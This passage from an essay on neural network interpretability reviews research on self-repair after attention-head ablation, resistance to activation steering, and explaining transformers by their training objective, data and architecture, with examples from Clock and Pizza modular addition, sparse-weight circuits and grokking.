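Rushing and Nanda traced some of the repair to a small number of MLP neurons. In over 40% of the cases they examined in Llama-7B, a single neuron of the 11,008 in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the direct effect of a particular head. Many of these neurons had been counteracting the head and did so less when it was removed. The neurons that compensated most also varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens studied. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely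 to have a single clear explanation.

Rushing and Nanda do offer an explanation for part of self-repair, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a rough prediction of the next token, which many layers improve. For example, an early component signals that a name needs copying, the first head able to copy one does so, and the signal then disappears. If that head is missing, the signal remains and a later head responds to it. As evidence for this, backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, and they start to do so in the original task when given the residual stream that the usual name movers read. Against the hypothesis, Rushing and Nanda mention anecdotal evidence that induction heads don't seem to benefit from self-repair.

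### Smaller models repaired more

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the repair into its sources. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name and called the direct contribution lost D. The harm H to the difference between the two names' logits is then

H = D − R − B − N

R is the reduction in suppression, B is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, ablating ten such heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. R accounted for 0.32 of this and B for 0.51, leaving about 0.14 for N.

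They then compared models of the Pythia family, all trained on the same data in the same order. Ablating the same number of heads would have damaged each model by a different amount, so they compared the models at the same direct loss of 0.5 logits.

| Logits | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression before the ablation | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Direct contribution lost (D) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repair from reduced suppression (R) | about 0.37 | about 0.05 |
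| Total repair | about 0.55 | about 0.12 |
| Harm to the output (H) | −0.05 | 0.38 |

The small model ended up slightly better off than before, while the large one lost about three quarters of the 0.5. Most of the small model's repair came from releasing suppression that was already there. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models first favour the right name too strongly and then correct for this, whereas large models need less correction. This fits their measurements, since the preference for the right name peaked before the last layer in the four smaller models and at the last layer in the two largest. They haven't tested the explanation by changing how much a model overshoots.

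The result covers only one task. It doesn't conflict with the 70% found in Chinchilla 7B, because McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers and used factual questions. But it does mean we can't safely assume that larger models repair themselves better.

### Opposition before any damage

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the conclusion that self-repair has no single explanation. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half the signal that separated true statements from false ones. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of this signal, λ, rather than simply removing it. At λ = 1 the neurons had their normal values, at λ = 0 they favoured neither answer, and at λ = −1 they had the values they would have for the opposite statement.

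They then measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the right answer. If a unit were a backup that switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay level as the signal weakened and then rise. They found something closer to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the signal is neutral, and γ is the slope of its response to the signal. With own = 0.5 and γ = −1, the unit contributes −0.5 at normal strength, 0.5 when the signal is neutral, and 1.5 when it is reversed. γ reliably differed from zero in 68 of the 81 units and was negative in 52 of those 68. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths reasonably well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

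Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair releases an opposition that was present all along. The lines are good evidence that these units respond gradually rather than switching on. "Opposition" is less accurate, because a unit can have a negative slope without contributing negatively in the intact model. The backup heads in GPT-2 small went from 0.57 to 1.68 after the ablation, which would also count as a negative slope, although together they were already helping before it. Ahmad and colleagues could test ten of the heads in that circuit, and seven followed a line, all with negative slopes. The question is open for the other three heads and for tasks other than these two.

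They attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The difference in interventions may explain the gap. Removing a head's output usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, while swapping a neuron's value for the one it has on the opposite statement doesn't necessarily do so.

Whole layers also oppose each other without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of the previous layer's contribution, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If both vectors have a length of 10, the second cancels 2 units of the first. Ablating the first layer would then also remove the correction, so the net loss along that direction would be 8 instead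 of 10. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2, which still shows self-repair, so the pattern can be only one source of self-repair.

### Recovery while the model writes

Transformers can also compensate over successive tokens. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain simple things while adding an irrelevant direction to the residual stream at every token. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. It began to write about standing and sitting, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. Its new answer was mostly relevant, although the steering continued.

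The model restarted in only 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses and improved in about half of those, or 3.8% of the total. In four smaller models the figure was below 1%, and none of 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart. McKenzie and colleagues counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed cases where a model returned to the subject without one. They also can't tell whether size, architecture or training caused the difference between models.

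Much of the effect probably comes from the model reading its own text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an off-topic beginning, it corrected itself more often than the steered model did. But reading doesn't seem to explain everything, because the steered model stayed on topic better after a spontaneous correction than after the researchers supplied an on-topic beginning of the same length. Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero reduced restarts by a quarter.

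In self-repair, by contrast, a later layer compensates before the model produces a token, so it cannot be reacting to a mistake in the text. The two could also change in opposite directions as models get larger, though the evidence comes from very different tests.

### Which biological compensation it resembles

The variation among lobsters would correspond to two models with different weights and the same behaviour. It is not much like self-repair, because researchers could compare the two models without ablating anything.

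Slow compensation doesn't describe self-repair either, because a model's weights stay fixed during an ablation. The counterpart of slow compensation in transformers is retraining after damage. In 2024 Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed up to half of the layers from some language models, retrained the rest briefly, and found little loss on question-answering tests. Training can also affect how much a model repairs itself later. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), extra training on sentences like the one about Mary and John increased the self-repair of one of the name movers, but this wasn't recovery because no damage had prompted the change.

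The closest biological match to self-repair in transformers is recovery within one trial, which is also fast and leaves the connections unchanged. But the mouse's silenced cortex regained its own activity after the light went off, with help from the other hemisphere. An ablated head never regains its output during the pass, because no later layer can send anything back to it. Only the model's output recovers, and usually only in part. McKenzie and colleagues' restarts also depend on a loop, as the mouse's recovery does, but the model recovers while the disturbance continues.

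Some self-repair also meets the definition of degeneracy, if the definition is applied to parts of one network instead of to different animals. Backup heads have different weights from the name movers and can do the same job. Normalisation doesn't qualify because it doesn't copy names, and neither does a suppressing head that only suppresses less. In GPT-2 XL, other components contributing more accounted for 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of self-repair, so at most that much could count as degeneracy.

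### Removing whole layers

Zou and colleagues begin their argument against purely circuit-based explanations with networks that keep working after an entire layer is removed. They were referring to a 2016 study of residual networks by Andreas Veit, Michael Wilber and Serge Belongie. These networks are image classifiers whose layers add to a running total, as transformer layers do. Removing almost any single layer from a 110-layer network barely affected its accuracy. In an older type of network, where each layer works only on the output of the one before it, removing a layer reduced accuracy to chance.

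Language models are tolerant too, though less so. In 2024 Vedang Lad, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones without retraining the models, which kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Removing middle layers did little harm, while changing the earliest and last layers did the most.

These averages are compatible with circuits that have no backup. Suppose a model has 20 layers, and each prediction depends on a circuit in just one of them, with the predictions spread evenly over the layers. Removing one layer would ruin every prediction that depends on it but leave the other 95% intact. To show that a particular circuit survives, researchers have to remove a layer that the circuit uses and test the model on the task the circuit performs.

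A Sherringtonian can also explain why the two types of image classifier differ in how well they tolerate losing a layer. The difference follows from how the layers are connected, which is what a circuit explanation describes. In a residual network, a message from layer 10 to layer 30 can bypass layer 20, so it still gets through if that layer is removed. In the older type, removing layer 20 destroys the only route.

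When a circuit loses one of its parts and still works, researchers can use circuit analysis to find out why. Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by ablating individual heads and tracing what changed, and McDougall and colleagues explained the suppressing heads by what they attend to. Gong and colleagues tested whether a circuit responds to the loss of the name movers as the full model does. The response of a circuit that included the name movers but not the backups differed from the model's by 0.47 logits. Adding the eight heads that their method ranked highest reduced the difference to 0.24. Tolerance of damage is therefore compatible with circuits, although the remaining difference shows that this circuit is incomplete.

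The argument still raises a difficulty for any circuit diagram drawn from the intact model alone. Such a diagram can leave out the heads that matter after an ablation, and those heads vary with what was ablated. From GPT-2 small's 144 heads, a researcher could remove any of 10,296 pairs or 487,344 sets of three. A complete list of the backups for each set would explain very little.

The Hopfieldian has a reasonable alternative here. If Rushing and Nanda are right that the name movers and their backups respond to the same signal in the residual stream, that signal explains why a later head takes over, whichever earlier heads are removed. It doesn't explain how much of the answer survives, which in Gupta and colleagues' models depended largely on how strongly particular heads had been suppressing the answer.

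## Explaining a network by its objective, architecture and learning rule

Researchers who found backup heads in transformers asked why training had produced them, and some suspected a detail of the training method, such as dropout. Two papers in 2019 proposed explaining whole networks by what shapes them during training. Blake Richards and colleagues urged neuroscientists to describe a brain by the objective that learning improves, the architecture through which signals travel, and the learning rule that changes the connections. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording argued that this may be the best account available, because there may be no short description of what the trained weights do.

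For a language model, the main objective is to make this loss small:

L = −Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

A correct token with a predicted probability of 0.25 adds 1.39 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.5 adds only 0.69. The architecture determines how the weights turn a text into these probabilities. The simplest learning rule, gradient descent, then adjusts every weight w a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

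w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2 and the step size η is 0.01, gradient descent changes the weight to 0.48. A full description of what produced the network also includes the training data, the only part that researchers can't write down in a few lines.

### Why the weights may have no short description

Lillicrap and Kording argue that a trained network is hard to compress into a description people can understand. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. People have long tried to write a similar list for Go, without success. Networks that classify photographs are hard to shrink below about 100,000 parameters, and even then nobody can interpret them. Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to the many separate facts about the world that such a network has to store. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber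 or foil and that clowns often hold them. No general principle implies these facts, so a system that uses them has to store them. The code that trains an image classifier, by contrast, takes up fewer than 100 lines.

Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, objects that better tools may make a theory intelligible that seems unintelligible today, and that a preference for simple theories is no guide to the truth. Her other point, that an explanation is always of a particular phenomenon and not of a whole object, seems to me more damaging. The circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small explains a preference for "Mary" over "John" without listing anything the model has learned about shops or drinks, and a short rule describes what an induction head does with any token. Lillicrap and Kording's argument is good against a complete and readable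 catalogue of what a network has learned, but much weaker against explaining a single behaviour.

Gao and Ganguli observed that knowing a network's objective, architecture and learning rule is not the same as understanding the network. To find out from these alone what the network will do with a given sentence, researchers would usually have to train it and run it.

### Inferring the recipe of a brain

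Neuroscientists have to infer a brain's objective. In *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021) propose inferring it from recordings of neural activity. They assume that each neuron responds in the way that best steers the network towards rewarded states, then calculate which rewards would make the observed responses optimal. The inferred rewards should predict how the network will adapt if its surroundings or structure change, which a description of its present activity would not do.

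Many combinations of objective, architecture and learning rule can fit the same recordings, which makes it hard to tell which one describes the brain. *Beyond the reducing valve* cites a large comparison in which artificial networks with quite different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual representations almost equally well. The problem is even harder if Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, are right that the brain optimises many objectives, which differ between areas and change as the animal develops.

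A wiring map may help with some of this. Lillicrap and Kording put the information in human DNA at no more than 6 billion bits, much of it redundant. For a brain with 100 trillion synapses, that is at most one bit for roughly every 17,000 synapses. Genes therefore cannot specify each connection, only general rules and repeated patterns. Lillicrap and Kording advise anatomists to look for those patterns instead of the exact connections between neurons, which learning probably determines. If Marblestone and colleagues are right, some of the inherited wiring also produces the signals that train the rest. A map could then reveal part of the brain's learning objective, even if nobody could read from it what the animal has learned.

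The developers of a transformer don't have this problem because they wrote the objective and the code and chose the data. They can also change one of these and train again. Outsiders are often closer to the neuroscientist's position. For example, OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's architecture or training data. Even developers cannot afford to retrain their largest model dozens of times for an experiment, so most controlled studies use small networks.

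### GPT-4 and the improbable answer

Outsiders can still make and test predictions based on what they know about a model's training. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) start from the fact that GPT-4's developers trained it mainly to predict the next word of internet text. They liken this to predicting an animal's abilities from the problems its ancestors faced. For example, Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds a year, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried seeds.

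In one test, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Decoding it takes no judgement about what a sentence is likely to say. They took 100 sentences from a news site, swapped some of the words for unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words to make the text even less probable. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones. When asked to reverse the order of the words in a sequence, it scored 97% if the answer was a probable sentence and 53% if it was not. Ignorance of spelling can't explain the errors, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of a set of single-token words correctly.

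Bayes' rule shows why the probability of the answer should matter:

P(answer | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | answer) × P(answer)

A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly might give the coded letters a likelihood of 0.6 if the answer is the correct but rare word, and 0.1 if the answer is a wrong word that is 20 times as common. Multiplying each likelihood by the word's relative frequency gives 0.6 for the correct word and 2 for the wrong one, so the model picks the wrong word. With perfect knowledge of the cipher, the wrong word's likelihood would be zero and its frequency would make no difference. GPT-4 made errors that look like this, such as decoding the made-up name "Annathon" as "Annabeth". McCoy and colleagues claim only that the model's behaviour should resemble that of a system that does this calculation, not that the model does it.

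They also predicted that the input's probability would matter less than the output's. When GPT-4 encoded sentences instead of decoding them, which made the sentence the input, its accuracy was 21% for probable sentences and 11% for improbable ones. They further predicted that the model would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal difficulty. Rot-13 is about 60 times as common in internet text as rot-2, which moves each letter two places, and GPT-4 was much better at rot-13.

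These results support the approach because the predictions came from the objective and the data alone, and people who assumed that GPT-4 simply applies a rule would not have made them. But the objective lets researchers predict only which of two conditions will be harder, not the actual figures of 51% and 13%. McCoy and colleagues also left out GPT-4's later training on instructions, and they could not train a second GPT-4 on text in which rot-2 was the common cipher.

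A follow-up by the same group, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), tested o1, the first model OpenAI trained specifically to reason. o1 did substantially better on many of the tasks but showed the same qualitative patterns. The added objective therefore weakened the influence of probability without removing it. Enough of this training might still remove it, and OpenAI probably also trained o1 on next-word prediction.

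### Changing the data and training again

Researchers get stronger evidence when they control the training. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked why language models can pick up a new pattern from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. This ability, called in-context learning, is not an explicit part of the training objective.

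Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on pictures of handwritten characters. Each sequence had eight pictures, each followed by a numerical label, then a ninth picture for the model to label. A character usually kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either memorise the label in its weights or look for the same character earlier in the sequence. To find out which it did, they tested the models on new characters with randomly assigned labels, which only the context could reveal, and on familiar characters that did not appear earlier in the sequence.

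For in-context learning to emerge, characters had to come in bursts, so that the one in question often appeared several times in the same sequence, and there had to be many different characters, each of them rare. Words have both properties. A surname, for example, may be absent from most articles and appear ten times in one. In most of the experiments, whatever improved in-context learning made the model worse at memorising.

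The two abilities coexisted only when some characters were much more common than others. Chan and colleagues varied this with a formula in which x is a character's rank, 1 being the most common:

p(x) ∝ 1/x^α

With α = 0, all characters are equally common, and the models learned from context but did not memorise. As α rose, they memorised the common characters and eventually lost the ability to learn from context. At α = 1, they both memorised and learned from context. The ten most common of the 12,800 characters make up about 29% of the data at α = 1, which leaves plenty of rare ones. Words in natural languages follow roughly the same distribution, but Chan and colleagues warn that the best value of α may depend on the training set-up.

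Chan and colleagues then replaced the transformer with recurrent networks of the same depth and size. These never did better than chance on new characters, so the data alone were not enough. Because they changed one factor at a time, Chan and colleagues could attribute the ability to particular properties of the data and the architecture, which McCoy and colleagues could not do for GPT-4. But the models Chan and colleagues trained were small and learned from images. Their account also explains only why copying from the context is useful, and explaining how a model does it requires something like the analysis of induction heads.

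### One task, two algorithms

A network's objective, architecture and learning rule need not determine the mechanism it learns, so the trained network still needs to be analyzed. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Nearly identical networks learned different ways to do it.

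On a 12-hour clock face, 2 lies at 60 degrees and 4 lies at 120. The algorithm that Zhong and colleagues called the Clock adds these angles to get 180 degrees, the position of 6. The one they called the Pizza averages the two positions on the face. Their midpoint lies in the direction of 90 degrees, and doubling that angle also leads to 6. The Pizza works poorly for numbers on opposite sides, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. Networks that use it therefore need several circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

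Transformers with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, and those that had to attend equally to both numbers tended to learn the Pizza. Different starting weights could also change which algorithm a network learned, and some networks used several in parallel. As with the lobsters' stomach circuits, we can't tell from correct output which mechanism produced it.

A defender of the proposal could reply that attention is part of the architecture, so a more detailed recipe would have predicted the difference. A recipe that includes the random starting weights and the order of the data determines every final weight, apart from rounding errors. But the only way to get a prediction from a recipe that detailed is to repeat the training, so it is no longer the compact account that Lillicrap and Kording wanted.

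Modern language models make this harder, because developers add objectives after next-word prediction. A common method rewards good answers and penalises the model for moving away from its pretrained behaviour. In theory, the best possible result is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the pretrained model prefers a common wrong answer to a rare right one by 20 to 1, and the right answer earns 1 more unit of reward. With β = 0.5, the reward favours the right answer by a factor of 7.4, so the wrong one still leads by 2.7 to 1. With β = 0.2, the factor is 148, and the right answer leads by about 7 to 1. Two developers could use the same objectives and get opposite behaviour, so an explanation by objectives also needs their relative weights. Developers seldom publish these for their best models.

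### Training for smaller circuits

Training can also determine how easy a network is to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) kept the usual training objective but set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every update. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections.

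Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze everything else at its average activity. In sparse models, these circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

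One task is to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this has nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to both kinds of mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text.

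Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. The model made that mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This suggests that researchers can learn something about ordinary models from a circuit found in a sparse one, though the models could be making the same mistake through different mechanisms.

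Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and making a model of a given size sparser worsens its predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is more capable and has smaller circuits, but Gao and colleagues have not scaled past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Even in sparse models, neurons in the more complex circuits often serve other functions too.

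Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights. They set a weight to zero, had a language model describe the places in the text where predictions changed most, and then restored the weight only in places that fit the description. The share of the damage that this repairs is

recovery = 1 − (loss with partial restoration − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

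Removing the weight might raise the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring the weight only after quotation marks lowers the loss to 2.002, the recovery is 80%. Restoring it everywhere except after quotation marks should then recover little. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim required a recovery of at least 75% in the described places and at most 25% elsewhere, and rejected descriptions that covered more than half of the text.

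On new text, about 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. In the fairest comparison, between a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories, the figures were 9.6% and 1.5%. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short description. A description that passes also specifies only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

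### Whether brains learn in a more modular way

Brains may have a comparable advantage if, as He and colleagues suggest, more local learning makes them more modular. Gradient descent changes each weight according to an error at the output, which it traces back through every later layer. A local rule uses only what is available at the synapse, for example

Δw = η × (activity of the sending cell) × (activity of the receiving cell)

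Under a local learning rule, distant parts of the brain have fewer ways to adjust to one another's errors, which might keep their functions separate. This is plausible but hard to test in a brain, and modules can also arise without local learning. In 2023 Jascha Achterberg and colleagues gave the units of recurrent networks positions in space and penalised long connections during training. The networks became modular even though they learned by ordinary gradient descent, so pressure to keep axons short could explain the brain's modules on its own.

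Lillicrap and Kording accept that strong modularity might make brains easier to understand than artificial networks. In that case, Sherringtonian explanations could work better in brains than in dense transformers, even though researchers can read every weight in a transformer and can barely trace the circuits in a brain.

### Following structure through training

Researchers can also watch a mechanism form during training, an approach that He and colleagues call developmental interpretability. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers can measure a language model's training in full, repeat it and alter it, which they cannot do with a brain's history. One of its examples is grokking, in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly begins to solve new ones.

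In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues looked inside a small transformer that grokked modular addition. The circuit for the general solution, a Clock circuit, had been growing steadily while the network still failed on new examples. Accuracy on those examples jumped only when training cleared away the memorised answers. The learning rule helps explain this because it penalised large weights, and the general solution needs less total weight than a long list of memorised answers. Testing only the network's answers would not have revealed the circuit's gradual growth.

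In 2024 Curt Tigges and colleagues tracked circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The components that perform a task tended to appear after similar amounts of text in models of different sizes. Later in training, different attention heads sometimes took over a role while the overall algorithm stayed the same. A diagram that names particular heads may therefore be accurate for only one stage of training, while a description of the roles can stay accurate for longer.

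The forum post *Interpretability through two lenses* draws a more Hopfieldian lesson from training. It cites a 2024 study by Jialin Mao and colleagues, who found that many image classifiers, with different architectures and training methods, moved through the same low-dimensional set of states as they learned. But those states describe the networks' predictions, not their internal activity, so two networks could follow the same path and still compute their answers differently, as the Clock and the Pizza do.

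### A constraint on circuits and populations

Sherringtonians and Hopfieldians disagree about how a network produces its behaviour, whereas its objective, data and learning rule mostly explain why it came to work that way. In terms of the bridge example, training is usually a second-level explainer, like the grade of the steel, so it makes more sense to treat it as a constraint on both views than as a third level beside them.

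He et al. describe a similar relation between Marr's levels. Knowing what problem a system solves narrows the search for its algorithm, and knowing its physical parts rules out algorithms those parts could not run. The objective fits this scheme because it describes the problem, but the learning rule does not fit, since it describes how the system changes rather than how it works at a given time.

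Training constrains the mechanism more tightly in some cases than in others. Shai and colleagues could predict their networks' belief-state geometry from the process that generated the training data alone, but the task did not determine which of at least two algorithms Zhong and colleagues' networks would learn. Sparse training leaves fewer connections to trace when explaining a circuit.

The objective comes closest to explaining a behaviour by itself when almost any network that meets the objective would behave the same way. For example, the objective is enough to explain why both of Zhong and colleagues' algorithms give the right sum. But only the algorithm explains why a network that uses the Pizza algorithm is less confident when two numbers lie nearly opposite each other on its circles.
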